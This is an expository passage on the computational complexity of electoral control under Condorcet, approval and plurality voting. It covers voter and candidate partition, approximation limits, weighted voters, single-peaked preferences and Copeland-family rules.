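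Young's rule can also give a different result when every voter is replaced by several identical ones. Young and Peter Fishburn showed this with an election of 37 voters and five candidates. Similarly, no group of the four ballots listed earlier makes *p* the Condorcet winner, but with two copies of each ballot, a group of five of the eight voters does. To fix this, Fishburn considered the limit as the number of copies grows. The yes/no variables then become fractions between 0 and 1, and Young had shown that the winners can be found by linear programming, for which fast algorithms exist.

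### How close a fast algorithm can come

Approval and Condorcet voting have the same label in the table above, but the problem can be solved approximately only for approval voting. There, Bui and colleagues rewrite the inequalities so that a known algorithm can solve them approximately. A new voter who does not approve of *p* never helps *p*, so the chair can ignore such voters. Each remaining voter either improves *p*'s position against a given rival or leaves it unchanged. If rival *d* has *g* more votes than *p*, the chair needs at least *g* + 1 new voters who approve of *p* but not of *d*.

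Computer scientists call a system of this type a covering program. In 2005, Stavros Kolliopoulos and Neal Young published an algorithm that solves such programs to within a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of inequalities. Here, that number is at most the number of rivals. The method also works for deleting voters, and it still works if some voters have more votes than others. In 2020, Robert Bredereck and co-authors obtained an equivalent result for the co-winner model, in which *g* votes are enough.

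No fast algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. The proof uses Set Cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. The elements become the rivals of *p*, and there are no registered voters. Each set becomes a voter in the pool who approves of *p* and of every element outside the set. Every added voter approves of *p*, so *p* wins alone exactly when each rival is missing from at least one added ballot, that is, when the chosen sets cover all the elements. The smallest number of voters that must be added therefore equals the smallest number of sets needed to cover the elements.

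Under Condorcet voting, a voter who prefers *p* to one rival often prefers another rival to *p*, and ignoring such voters would lose useful support. The system therefore keeps its −1 terms, so it isn't a covering program. Since even finding a successful set of voters is NP-complete, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set at most ten, or even a thousand, times as large as necessary.

The next table extends the comparison to the other NP-hard control problems for plurality, Condorcet and approval voting. Eric Brelsford proved the result for adding candidates in 2007, and Bui and colleagues completed the list. The "None" entries hold on the assumption that P and NP differ.

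| Control problem | What a fast algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Approval, constructive, adding or deleting voters | A solution within a logarithmic factor of the smallest |
| Condorcet, constructive, adding or deleting voters | None |
| Plurality, constructive, deleting candidates | A solution at most *m* times the smallest, for *m* candidates |
| Plurality, destructive, deleting candidates | None |
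| Plurality, adding candidates, either goal | None |
| All NP-complete partition problems | None |

The guarantee for deleting candidates under plurality is weak, because deleting every rival already achieves it. Partition problems allow no approximation, because an algorithm that always found a working partition would solve the original problem.

### Few candidates

The hardness proofs need a growing number of candidates, at least one for each element. With three candidates, there are six possible rankings. Voters with the same ranking are interchangeable, so the chair only has to decide how many voters with each ranking to add. If the limit is 20 voters, there are at most 21⁶, or about 86 million, combinations to check, whereas a pool of 1,000 voters has more than 10⁴¹ subsets of 20.

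For any fixed number of candidates, the number of ways to choose how many voters of each type to add or remove grows only as a power of the number of voters, so constructive voter control is easy under both Condorcet and approval voting. A better method uses an integer program with a variable for the number of voters of each type. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programs with a fixed number of variables can be solved quickly. Neither method scales well with the number of candidates, because ten candidates already have more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

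A small limit on how many voters the chair can add or remove simplifies the chair's problem less than a small number of candidates does. The chair can still try every set within the limit, but a pool of 1,000 voters contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

*Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) proves that if voters carry different weights, as shareholders do, constructive control by adding or deleting voters is NP-complete under Condorcet voting even with only three candidates. Suppose the chair wants *p* to win. One registered voter with weight 1 ranks *p* > *a* > *b*, and another with weight 10 ranks *b* > *p* > *a*. The chair may add any of four voters with weights 2, 4, 6 and 8, who all rank *a* > *p* > *b*. The added weight must be more than 9 for *p* to beat *b* and less than 11 for *p* to beat *a*, so the chair must find voters whose weights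 sum to exactly 10, such as those with weights 2 and 8.

- Against *b*, candidate *p* has 1 + T votes to 10, so T must be at least 10.
- Against *a*, candidate *p* has 11 votes to T, so T must be at most 10.

The chair must choose weights that total exactly 10, such as 2 and 8. The general problem is to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem called Partition. If the total T is too small, *b* is the Condorcet winner, and if it is too large, *a* is. The proof therefore covers every voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. The problem is hard only when the weights are large, since with small weights the chair could list all the possible totals.

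Under approval voting, the chair can always add the heaviest voters first among those with identical ballots that include *p*, because *p* gains at least as much as any rival. Faliszewski and colleagues prove this for elections in which everyone approves of the same number of candidates, and the argument carries over to approval voting. This can fail under Condorcet voting, where a heavier voter who ranks *a* > *p* > *b* helps *p* more against *b* but also hurts *p* more against *a*.

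Hard cases may not come up in practice, even with many candidates and without the single-peaked preferences that make many control problems easy. Polyakovskiy and colleagues used CPLEX, a commercial solver, to run their integer programs on real elections from PrefLib. An ordinary personal computer quickly found the best possible solution for every test election, and it also handled larger and harder ones in reasonable time.

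## Splitting an election into rounds

Instead of adding or deleting candidates or voters, a chair can partition an election so that some or all of the candidates must survive a first round to reach the final. Elections without a winner matter most for this type of control, because a first round that elects nobody can eliminate several strong candidates at once.

The chair can split an election into rounds in three ways. In partition of candidates, the chair divides the candidates into two groups, and one group competes in a first round while the other goes straight to the final. In run-off partition, each group has its own first round. In partition of voters, the chair divides the voters into two groups, V₁ and V₂, and each group votes on all the candidates. In all three, the whole electorate votes in the final.

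Under the ties-eliminate rule, a candidate survives a first round only by being its sole winner, while under ties-promote all the winners survive. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used neither rule in their fast algorithm for voter partition under plurality voting, and instead required the chair to find a split that avoided ties. Hemaspaandra and colleagues introduced the two rules in *Anyone but Him* and found that partition of voters under plurality voting is easy with ties-eliminate, where each half nominates at most one candidate, but NP-complete with ties-promote, where any set of candidates might advance.

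Condorcet voting never has tied winners and so needs no tie rule, but if a first round has no Condorcet winner, nobody from it reaches the final. If nobody else reaches the final, the election has no winner. The definition of run-off partition relies on elections being allowed to have no winner, as Carleton and colleagues point out in *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types*. With only one candidate, one of the two groups is empty and cannot elect anyone.

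### How a candidate whom everyone ranks last can win

Suppose three voters rank *abdc*, *bdac* and *dabc*. All three put *c* last, so *c* loses every pairwise contest by 3 to 0. The other three candidates form a majority cycle, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *d* and *d* beats *a*, each by 2 to 1.

The chair puts *a*, *b* and *d* in one group and *c* alone in the other. The group of three has no Condorcet winner, so nobody advances from it. Candidate *c* reaches the final alone, either by skipping the first round or by winning it unopposed. Condorcet voting always elects a lone candidate, so *c* wins. To get the same result by deleting candidates, the chair would have to remove all three rivals.

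To find out whether a split of the candidates can elect a given candidate *p*, the chair needs to try only one, with *p* alone in one group and all the rivals in the other. There are three possible outcomes:

1. The rivals have no Condorcet winner among themselves. Then *p* wins unopposed.
2. The rivals have a Condorcet winner *w*, and *p* beats *w*. Then *p* wins the final.
3. The rivals have a Condorcet winner *w*, and *p* loses to *w* or ties. Then this split fails, and so does every other. If *p* and *w* are in the same first round, *p* can't win it. If they are not, *w* reaches the final, either by skipping the first round or by beating every rival in it, and *p* fails to beat *w* there.

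The test works for both partition and run-off partition of candidates, and it requires only counting pairwise contests. Condorcet voting is therefore vulnerable to both types of control, as Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1992.

With an odd number of voters there are no pairwise ties, so in the third outcome *w* beats everybody, including *p*, and is the Condorcet winner of the whole election. When the number of voters is odd, the chair can therefore elect any candidate by splitting the candidates, unless there is a Condorcet winner, in which case no split can elect anybody else. The 2021 Minneapolis council election had a cycle among its top three candidates and no pairwise ties. Under Condorcet voting, a chair could have elected any of the five candidates on those ballots by splitting the candidates, including the one who lost to all the others.

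With an even number of voters, a tie can prevent the chair from electing some candidates. With the votes *acb*, *acb*, *bac* and *cba*, candidate *a* beats *c*, *c* beats *b*, and *a* and *b* tie. The chair can elect *a* by having *c* face *b* first, because *c* wins and then loses to *a*. The chair can also elect *c* by having *a* face *b* first, because the tie eliminates both. But the chair can't elect *b*, because even if *a* faces *c* first, *a* wins and then ties with *b*.

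Destructive control by splitting the candidates is impossible under Condorcet voting. Unique-WARP implies that a Condorcet winner wins any first round they take part in, and then the final. Approval voting is also immune to this kind of control, for the same reason, when the chair targets a sole winner.

### Ties in place of cycles

Approval ballots can't produce a cycle, but a tie can have the same effect. In an example from Hemaspaandra and colleagues, one voter approves of {*a*, *b*, *c*} and another of {*a*, *b*}. Candidates *a* and *b* tie with two votes each, and *c* has one. The chair puts *a* and *b* in one group and *c* in the other. Under ties-eliminate, *a* and *b* both drop out, and *c* wins.

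Under ties-eliminate, only a sole approval winner advances from a first round, and that candidate is also the Condorcet winner of the ballots. The test for a single split therefore still applies. A chair can make *p* the sole winner exactly when *p* already is, or when at least two rivals tie for the highest score in the election, whatever *p*'s own score. For example, if 50 voters all approve of *a* and *b* and nobody approves of *c*, the chair can still make *c* the sole winner.

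Under ties-promote, a chair can never change the result by splitting the candidates:

1. Let W be the set of candidates with the highest score in the original election.
2. A candidate's approval score doesn't depend on who else is running, so nobody in any group has a higher score than a member of W. Each member of W therefore either skips the first round or is among its winners.
3. All first-round winners advance, so every member of W reaches the final.
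4. The members of W again have the highest score there, so the final elects exactly W.

In the example, *a* and *b* both reach the final and tie for the win with two votes each, whatever the chair does with *c*. The argument applies to both constructive and destructive control, whether or not a shared victory counts as winning.

### Keeping a Condorcet winner out of the final

Splitting the voters can defeat a Condorcet winner, which splitting the candidates cannot do. In the election with seven voters from the first section, *c* beats *a* and *b* by 4 to 3 each. The chair can split the voters as follows:

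| Half | Rankings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ | *cab*, *acb* | *a* and *c* tie 1–1, so nobody wins |
| V₂ | *cab*, *cba*, *bac*, *bca*, *abc* | *b* beats *a* 3–2 and *c* 3–2 |

Only *b* reaches the final, so *b* wins the election. If *c* had also reached the final, *c* would have beaten *b* by 4 to 3. The split therefore prevents *c* from winning as well as making *b* the winner.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds such a split whenever one exists. It relies on a Condorcet winner *c* winning any final they reach, because the whole electorate votes there. The chair therefore has to stop *c* in both halves, so some rival must tie with or beat *c* in each half. The same rival can't do this in both halves, because they would then tie with or beat *c* in the whole electorate. Control is therefore impossible if *c* has only one rival.

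The algorithm tries every pair of rivals *a* and *b*. It sorts the voters by how they rank the three candidates and counts four types:

| Ranking of the three candidates | Number of voters | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *c* first | F | 3 |
| *c* last | L | 2 |
| *a* > *c* > *b* | A | 1 |
| *b* > *c* > *a* | B | 1 |

The aim is for *a* to hold off *c* in V₁ and for *b* to do so in V₂. The chair puts all A voters who rank *a* > *c* > *b* into V₁, together with the same number of voters who rank *c* first, or all of these if there are fewer. Everybody else goes into V₂. In V₁, *a* has at least as many supporters as *c*. In V₂, *b* has B + L supporters, and *c* has the voters who rank *c* first and did not fit into V₁. So *b* at least ties with *c* if

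F − L ≤ A + B.

If this condition fails, no split works for this pair. The lead of *a* over *c* in V₁ and the lead of *b* over *c* in V₂ add up to at most L + A + B − F, which is then negative, so at least one of the leads is negative. If the algorithm finds no suitable pair, the chair can't stop *c*.

The four numbers add up to the number of voters, so the condition holds exactly when at most half of the voters prefer *c* to both rivals. A chair can therefore stop a Condorcet winner *c* exactly when two such rivals exist. In the example, three of the seven voters prefer *c* to both. No split can stop a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first among all candidates.

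The same idea works for approval voting under ties-eliminate. The chair can stop a sole winner *c* exactly when there are two rivals, *a* and *b*, such that the voters who approve of *c* but neither rival don't outnumber those who approve of at least one rival but not *c*. For example, suppose four voters approve only of *c*, three only of *a* and three only of *b*. The chair can put two of *c*'s supporters with *a*'s three in one half, and the other two with *b*'s three in the other. Then *c* loses both halves by 3 to 2 and is eliminated.

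### A correction after 19 years

Under ties-promote, *c* reaches the final even after a tie, so *a* and *b* must each finish strictly ahead of *c* in their halves. This requires two things:

- The voters who approve of *a* or *b* but not of *c* must outnumber those who approve of *c* but neither rival by at least two, one for each half.
- Some voter must approve of *a* but not *c*, and some voter must approve of *b* but not *c*.

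Hemaspaandra and colleagues' 2007 proof stated the second requirement too strictly. It ruled out a pair unless at least one voter approved only of *a* among the three candidates and at least one approved only of *b*. This left out voters who approve of both *a* and *b* but not *c*, even though they can help either rival. Kerstin Neu found an example on which the algorithm failed, and the authors published a correction in March 2026.

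Their counterexample has seven voters:

| Ballot | Voters | Half |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *c*} | 2 | V₁ |
| {*a*} | 1 | V₁ |
| {*b*, *c*} | 3 | V₂ |
| {*a*, *b*} | 1 | V₂ |

In the whole electorate, *c* has five votes, and *a* and *b* have four each, so *c* is the sole winner. In V₁, *a* beats *c* by 3 to 2, and in V₂, *b* beats *c* by 4 to 3, so *c* is eliminated and the final is a 4–4 tie between *a* and *b*. The old algorithm would have reported that control was impossible, because no voter approves only of *b*.

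The correction also describes an election with eight voters in which nobody approves only of *a* or only of *b*, but it misstates two of the ballots. It lists three ballots {*a*, *c*}, three {*b*, *c*} and two {*b*}. The last two must be {*a*, *b*}, because otherwise every voter who approves of *a* also approves of *c*, and *a* can never finish ahead of *c*. With the corrected ballots, the chair puts one of the two {*a*, *b*} voters in each half, and *a* and *b* each win their half by 4 to 3.

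The theorem still holds, so approval voting is vulnerable to destructive control by partition of voters under both tie rules, and the corrected algorithm finds a suitable split whenever one exists.

### Electing a chosen candidate by splitting the voters

A constructive chair must make *p* win one part of the electorate and ensure that the other part sends nobody to the final who can stop *p*. It can help greatly if the other part elects nobody. For example, four voters might rank the candidates *abdp*, *bdap*, *dabp* and *pabd*. If the last voter forms one part and the other three form the second, *p* wins the first part, and the second has a majority cycle and elects nobody. *p* then wins the election, although three of the four voters rank *p* last.

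Finding such a split is hard in general. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that Condorcet voting is resistant to constructive control by partition of voters, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved the same for approval voting under both tie rules. The approval voting proofs again use exact covers.

Take the earlier problem with nine elements and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, where three triples must contain every element exactly once. For ties-promote, the candidates are the nine elements, the chair's favourite *p*, and two others, *x* and *y*. There are 17 voters:

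- four voters, one for each triple, who approve of *y* and the three elements of the triple
- four voters who approve of *p* and of enough elements to give every element the same total as *p*
- four voters who approve only of *x*
- five voters who approve of everybody except *x*

Everyone except *x* then has nine votes, and *x* has four, so *p* can beat only *x* in the final. Under ties-promote, *p* and *x* must each win one half alone.

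Each element has the same total number of votes as *p*, so *p* can beat every element in V₁ only if each element has more votes than *p* in V₂. Only the triple voters approve of elements without approving of *p*, so the triples of the voters in V₂ must together contain every element. Each triple voter also approves of *y*, and *x* must beat *y* in V₂ with only four votes, so V₂ contains at most three triple voters. Three triples contain all nine elements only if they form an exact cover.

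Candidate *p* wins if V₂ consists of the voters for {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} together with the four supporters of *x*. In V₂, *x* then has four votes, *y* has three and each element has one. In V₁, *p* has nine votes, each element has eight and *y* has six. In the final, *p* beats *x* by 9 to 4.

This construction fails under ties-eliminate, because *p* would also win if V₂ ended in a tie. Hemaspaandra and her co-authors therefore change the votes so that *p* needs V₂ to end in a tie between *x* and *y*. If the triples in V₂ form an exact cover, *x* and *y* tie, nobody advances from V₂, and *p* wins unopposed. If V₂ contains too many triple voters, *y* wins V₂ alone and beats *p* in the final. If it contains too few, some element is missing from the cover, and *p* doesn't win V₁ alone.

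The next table lists all the results for partition in the unique-winner model. Partition and run-off partition of candidates have the same labels, so they share a row.

| Kind of control | Condorcet | Approval, ties-eliminate | Approval, ties-promote | Plurality, ties-eliminate | Plurality, ties-promote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive, candidates | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Immune | Resistant | Resistant |
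| Destructive, candidates | Immune | Immune | Immune | Resistant | Resistant |
| Constructive, voters | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| Destructive, voters | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant |

### Different splits, same problem

Three kinds of partition, two tie rules, two goals and two winner models make 24 partition problems. Some of them are the same problem, because they have the same answer for every election. In *Search versus Decision*, Hemaspaandra and colleagues noticed in 2012 that partition and run-off partition of candidates coincide for destructive control in the co-winner model, whichever tie rule applies. Researchers had until then proved results for both without realising that they were proving the same thing twice. By the paper's journal version in 2020, the number of coinciding pairs had grown to seven:

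- Under ties-eliminate, four destructive problems coincide, namely partition and run-off partition of candidates in each of the two winner models. Four problems make six pairs.
- Under ties-promote, partition and run-off partition of candidates coincide for destructive control in the co-winner model, which makes one more pair.

These coincidences hold under every voting rule. The reason for the first group is that ties-eliminate treats a tie in the first round like a defeat:

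1. Suppose some split stops *p* from being the sole winner. Then either *p* drops out in the first round or *p* reaches the final and doesn't win it alone.
2. In both cases there is a group D of candidates, either *p*'s first-round group or the finalists, that contains *p* and in which *p* is not the sole winner.
3. The chair can now hold a first round among the members of D and put everyone else in the other group. Since *p* isn't the sole winner in D, ties-eliminate removes *p*.
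4. So *p* doesn't reach the final, and can be neither its sole winner nor one of several winners.

In all four problems, the chair can therefore succeed exactly when *p* belongs to some group D of candidates in which *p* is not the sole winner. The same condition applies when the chair may delete any number of rivals. Under ties-promote, a tied *p* would advance, so the argument works only if *p* isn't a winner in D at all. This is why only the co-winner versions coincide under that rule.

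In *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, Carleton and colleagues proved that no other pair among the 44 standard problems coincides under every rule. They also found 14 further pairs that coincide under approval voting. Nine of these arise because two more problems, destructive partition and destructive run-off partition of candidates under ties-promote in the unique-winner model, join the group of four. No split of the candidates can stop a sole approval winner from winning alone, and a candidate who isn't the sole winner at the start can always be kept from becoming one. The answer to all six problems is therefore yes exactly when *p* isn't the sole winner of the original election.

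Four more pairs come from constructive control, where partition and run-off partition of candidates coincide for each combination of tie rule and winner model. The last pair is destructive partition of voters under ties-eliminate in the two winner models. If *p* reaches the final and a rival *d* ties with or beats *p* there, the chair can instead put all the voters in one half. Then *p* isn't the sole winner of that half, and in the other half all candidates tie at zero, so nobody advances. Either way, *p* doesn't reach the final.

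Condorcet voting has even more coincidences. It is weakly resolute, so neither the tie rule nor the winner model makes any difference, and the 24 problems reduce to six. Partition and run-off partition of candidates then coincide for destructive control, as they do under every rule, and for constructive control, because the same single split decides both. This leaves four different problems, one for each combination of goal (constructive or destructive) and what the chair splits (candidates or voters). Of the 276 pairs among the 24 problems, 68 coincide.

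The four problems are all different. In the first example, splitting the candidates can elect *c*, whom everyone ranks last, but splitting the voters can't. In the election with seven voters, splitting the voters can stop *c*, but splitting the candidates can't. By the theorem of Chavrimootoo and colleagues, a constructive problem is never the same as a destructive one.

Condorcet voting also explains a correction that Carleton and colleagues made in 2024. They had claimed that, under ties-promote in the unique-winner model, constructive partition and run-off partition of candidates coincide for every rule with Unique-WARP. They argued that the answer to both problems is yes only if *p* is already the sole winner. This fails under Condorcet voting, because *c* can win the first example without being the Condorcet winner. The corrected theorem applies only to strongly voiced rules, which always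 elect somebody, and it requires that tied winners as well as sole winners keep winning when other candidates are removed. The two problems do coincide under Condorcet voting, but for a different reason.

### Finding the split

Two problems with the same answer may still need different splits. In the earlier plurality election, three voters rank *cabd*, two rank *adbc* and two rank *bdac*, so *c* wins. In a run-off partition, the groups {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} keep *c* from winning, because *c* loses the first round to *a* by 4 to 3. In a partition of candidates, only one of the groups holds a first round. If it is {*a*, *c*}, *c* loses as before. If it is {*b*, *d*}, *b* advances, and *c* wins the final with three first places to two each for *a* and *b*.

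Carleton and colleagues proved in *Search versus Search* that a chair can quickly convert a successful split for one problem in a coinciding pair into a successful split for the other, provided that election winners are easy to compute. For destructive control by splitting the candidates, the chair finds the election in which *p* failed and makes its candidates a first-round group. For approval voting, they showed that a fast algorithm can find a successful split for every problem in the coinciding pairs, or report that none exists.

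A rule can also make it easy to tell whether a split exists but hard to find one. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that such rules exist for partition of voters and for constructive partition of candidates, under an assumption that holds if factoring large integers is hard. Their rules are artificial. In one, the candidates' names encode a logic puzzle that is guaranteed to have a solution, and the chair's favourite wins only if the split encodes a solution.

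This can't happen with destructive control by splitting the candidates. Under ties-eliminate, for example, a chair with a fast way to tell whether some split stops *p* can find such a split by going through the rivals once. The chair removes each rival in turn and checks whether *p* can still be stopped. If so, the rival stays out, and otherwise the chair puts the rival back. The remaining candidates form a group in which *p* isn't the sole winner, and the chair can hold the first round among them.

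## Elections where a winner is guaranteed

Condorcet voting elects nobody when no candidate beats all the others. Apart from ties, this can't happen if the voters' preferences are single-peaked. If they aren't, a group can still guarantee a winner by switching to a rule with a fallback.

### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

Suppose an election is about one issue, such as taxes, and the candidates stand in a line from the lowest-tax position to the highest. Preferences are single-peaked if, on each side of a voter's favourite, the voter likes candidates less the further they are from that favourite. The voter can rank candidates on opposite sides in any order relative to each other. If the line is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, a voter whose favourite is *b* can rank *bacd*, *bcad* or *bcda*.

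Equivalently, among any three candidates, no voter ranks the middle one last. The rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab* break this condition on every possible line, because each candidate comes last once.

The economist Duncan Black introduced the model in 1948 and showed that an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences always has a Condorcet winner. The proof is short:

1. Line up the *n* voters by the positions of their favourites. Let *x* be the favourite of the median voter, who has equally many voters on each side.
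2. Take any rival *d* to the right of *x*. The median voter and everyone to the left of the median voter have favourites at *x* or to its left.
3. For all these voters, *x* lies between their favourite and *d*, or is their favourite, so they prefer *x* to *d*. There are (*n* + 1)/2 of them, which is a majority.
4. The same argument with left and right exchanged covers the rivals to the left of *x*. So *x* beats everybody.

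The winner need not have many first places. If five voters' favourites are *a*, *a*, *b*, *c* and *c*, then *b* wins with one.

### Even electorates can still end without a winner

With an even number of voters there are two median voters. If they share a favourite, that candidate is the Condorcet winner. If they don't, there is no Condorcet winner, and the weak Condorcet winners are their two favourites and every candidate between them (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2015, *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*). For example, if one voter ranks the candidates *abc* and the other *cba*, every pairwise contest ends 1–1. Condorcet voting therefore elects nobody, although all three candidates are weak Condorcet winners, including *b*, who is neither voter's favourite.

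When preferences are single-peaked, only ties can leave an election without a unique winner. Preferences stay single-peaked when candidates drop out. This means any three candidates include one who loses to neither of the other two, so no three can form a majority cycle.

When the number of voters is even, adding or removing one voter with single-peaked preferences makes it odd and so produces a Condorcet winner. A chair who may delete one voter can choose between the two median voters' favourites. Deleting someone from the right half of the line-up makes the left median voter's favourite win, and deleting someone from the left half makes the right median voter's favourite win. Those two candidates are therefore the winners under Young's rule, which elects whoever needs the fewest deletions to become the Condorcet winner. Finding Young's winners is very hard in general, but for single-peaked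 electorates it only requires finding the median voters' favourites.

### Control becomes easy to compute

Under Condorcet voting, a chair who adds or deletes voters to elect *p* normally has to satisfy one inequality for each rival, and deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. With single-peaked preferences, only *p*'s neighbours on the line matter. Let L, P and R be the numbers of voters whose favourites are to the left of *p*, at *p* and to the right of *p*. All the voters counted in L prefer the left neighbour to *p*, and everybody else prefers *p*, so *p* beats the left neighbour exactly when

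P + R > L.

Likewise, *p* beats the right neighbour exactly when P + L > R. If *p* beats a neighbour, it also beats every candidate beyond that neighbour by at least the same margin. The chair can treat voters in the same group as interchangeable and try every combination of how many to add from each of the three groups. With a limit of 20 added voters, there are fewer than 10,000 combinations.

Suppose the candidates' order on the line is *a*, *p*, *b*, and two registered voters favour *a*, one favours *p* and five favour *b*. Then *p* beats *a* by 6 to 2 but loses to *b* by 3 to 5. Adding three voters who favour *a* lets *p* win both contests 6 to 5, and so the election, even though no new voter ranks *p* first.

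Adding the two inequalities shows that P must be at least one. A chair with no limit on deletions can therefore make *p* the Condorcet winner exactly when some voter ranks *p* first, by deleting all the other voters. Bui and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete when preferences need not be single-peaked.

Brandt and colleagues proved that control by adding, deleting or partitioning voters takes polynomial time under Condorcet voting when preferences are single-peaked. These are the only standard kinds of control to which Condorcet voting is resistant in general. If the number of voters is also odd, there is always a Condorcet winner, who survives every split of the candidates, so splitting them can't change the result.

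Splitting the voters can still change the result. Suppose three voters have the rankings *abp*, *bap* and *pba*, which are single-peaked on the line *a*, *b*, *p*. Candidate *b* is the Condorcet winner. If the chair puts the last voter in one group and the first two in another, *p* wins the first group, while *a* and *b* tie in the second and neither advances. So *p* wins the election, although two of the three voters rank *p* last.

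Brandt and colleagues find such splits by grouping them into classes. They explain the method for a rule that elects all the weak Condorcet winners:

1. The winners in each half form an unbroken stretch of the line, so four endpoints describe the winners of both halves. The algorithm tries every choice of endpoints that would make *p* win the final.
2. The endpoints divide the line into at most nine regions, counting each endpoint as a region of its own.
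3. Who wins a half depends only on how many of its voters have favourites in each region, and not on which voters they are.
4. The algorithm therefore goes through the possible numbers and tests one split for each combination.

With *m* candidates and *n* voters, the algorithm takes at most about *m*⁴ × *n*⁷ tests. This bound is polynomial, but for ten candidates and 100 voters it is about 10¹⁸, so the algorithm can be too slow to use as it stands.

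### The greedy method for approval voting

Approval ballots are single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered so that each voter approves of a consecutive group of them, or of none. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009), in *The Shield that Never Was*, proved that constructive control by adding or deleting voters can be solved in polynomial time for such ballots, whether or not a tie for first place counts as a win. Without the single-peaked restriction, both problems are NP-complete.

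Suppose the chair wants *p* to be the sole winner and may add voters from a pool. Only pool voters who approve of *p* are useful. One may approve of *p* and several candidates to its left, and another of *p* and several to its right, so neither is clearly the better choice. Faliszewski and colleagues avoid this difficulty by dealing with one rival at a time:

1. Start with the nearest rival *r* to the right of *p* who has at least as many votes as *p*.
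2. Only pool voters whose stretch ends before *r* help *p* against *r*, so the chair must add enough of these to put *p* one vote ahead.
3. Among them, choose the voters whose stretches reach least far to the left. Where the stretch ends between *p* and *r* doesn't matter, since the candidates there started behind *p* and can't gain more votes than *p*.
4. Update the scores and move on to the next rival to the right who isn't yet behind *p*. When none is left, do the same on the left.

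No other choice in step 3 is better, because any successful set must contain enough voters who stop before *r*, and replacing them with the chosen voters gives no extra votes to rivals on the left or to rivals from *r* onwards.

For example, suppose the candidates are ordered *a*, *b*, *p*, *c*, *d* on the line. Four registered voters approve only of *a*, one approves only of *b*, two approve only of *p*, and three approve of both *c* and *d*. The pool contains the ballots {*a*, *b*, *p*}, {*b*, *p*}, {*b*, *p*}, {*p*, *c*} and {*p*, *c*, *d*}, and the chair may add three voters.

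| Stage | *a* | *b* | *p* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| After adding both {*b*, *p*} voters to overtake *c* | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| After adding the {*p*, *c*} voter to overtake *a* | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If the chair had used the {*a*, *b*, *p*} voter against *c*, *a* would have gained a vote too, and three additions would not have been enough.

Plurality voting is resistant to every kind of control by adding or deleting candidates, but it loses all those resistances when preferences are single-peaked. The candidates then lie on a line, and a newcomer can take first places only from the nearest candidate on each side, so an algorithm can process the candidates in order instead of trying every combination of spoilers.

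The chair doesn't need to know the line in advance, because fast algorithms find one from the ballots if it exists. If a control problem is easy in general, it also stays easy for single-peaked electorates. (For manipulation this can fail. Faliszewski and colleagues built an artificial rule that is easy for three voters to manipulate in general but hard when preferences are single-peaked.)

Weighted votes are an exception to the pattern. The earlier proof that constructive control by adding weighted voters is NP-complete under Condorcet voting uses only the rankings *pab*, *bpa* and *apb*. Nobody ranks *p* last, so these preferences are single-peaked on the line *a*, *p*, *b*, and the problem is also NP-complete for single-peaked electorates.

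### When a few voters deviate

Faliszewski and colleagues call single-peakedness a widely studied but extreme model, since some voters will judge the candidates on a different issue. One such voter can be enough to remove the Condorcet winner. For example, if the candidates are ordered *a*, *b*, *c* on a line, the rankings *abc* and *bca* are single-peaked but *cab* is not, and the three together form the majority cycle.

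Large electorates are less easily disrupted by a few voters whose preferences don't fit the line. Suppose *x* is the Condorcet winner among the voters whose preferences do fit. If *x* beats one neighbour on the line by 31 votes and the other by more, then 30 deviating voters can't stop *x* from winning, because each of them changes a margin by at most one.

The greedy method for approval voting also tolerates some deviation. Registered voters can cast any ballots, because the method uses only the total scores those ballots give the candidates. If ten voters in the pool deviate, the chair can try each of the 1,024 ways to choose which of them to add, and use the greedy method for the rest. The number of attempts doubles with each deviating voter, so the method takes polynomial time only if the number of deviating voters grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size. Brandt and colleagues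 report the same limit for bribery under approval voting.

The two-neighbour test for Condorcet voting fails more easily. In the cycle above, *a* beats its only neighbour *b*, and so passes the test, but loses to *c*. If any voter deviates, the chair has to go back to checking *p* against every rival.

### Rules with a fallback

The Copeland family of rules scores candidates by their pairwise contests. A candidate gets one point for each victory, nothing for each defeat and α points for each tie, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The candidates with the most points win. "Copeland voting" usually means α = ½, though some authors use the term for α = 0. With α = 1, the rule is called Llull voting, which the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull proposed in the thirteenth century for electing abbots and bishops.

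A Condorcet winner among *m* candidates has *m* − 1 points, and every other candidate has at most *m* − 2 because they lost to the Condorcet winner. All these rules therefore elect the Condorcet winner alone when there is one. In the three-voter cycle, every candidate has one victory and one defeat, so all three tie as winners with one point each.

Ties occur only when the number of voters is even, so α makes no difference when it is odd. The next table gives the winners of two four-voter elections that have no Condorcet winner.

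| Votes | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *acb*, *acb*, *bac*, *cba* | {*a*, *c*} | {*a*} | {*a*} |
| *abc*, *acb*, *bac*, *cba* | {*a*} | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*} |

Schulze voting and ranked pairs also depend on the size of each victory. Under Schulze voting, the strength of a chain of victories is its smallest margin. A candidate *x* wins unless some rival has a stronger chain to *x* than *x* has to that rival. Ranked pairs, as explained earlier, confirms the largest victories first and elects the candidate at the top of the resulting ranking.

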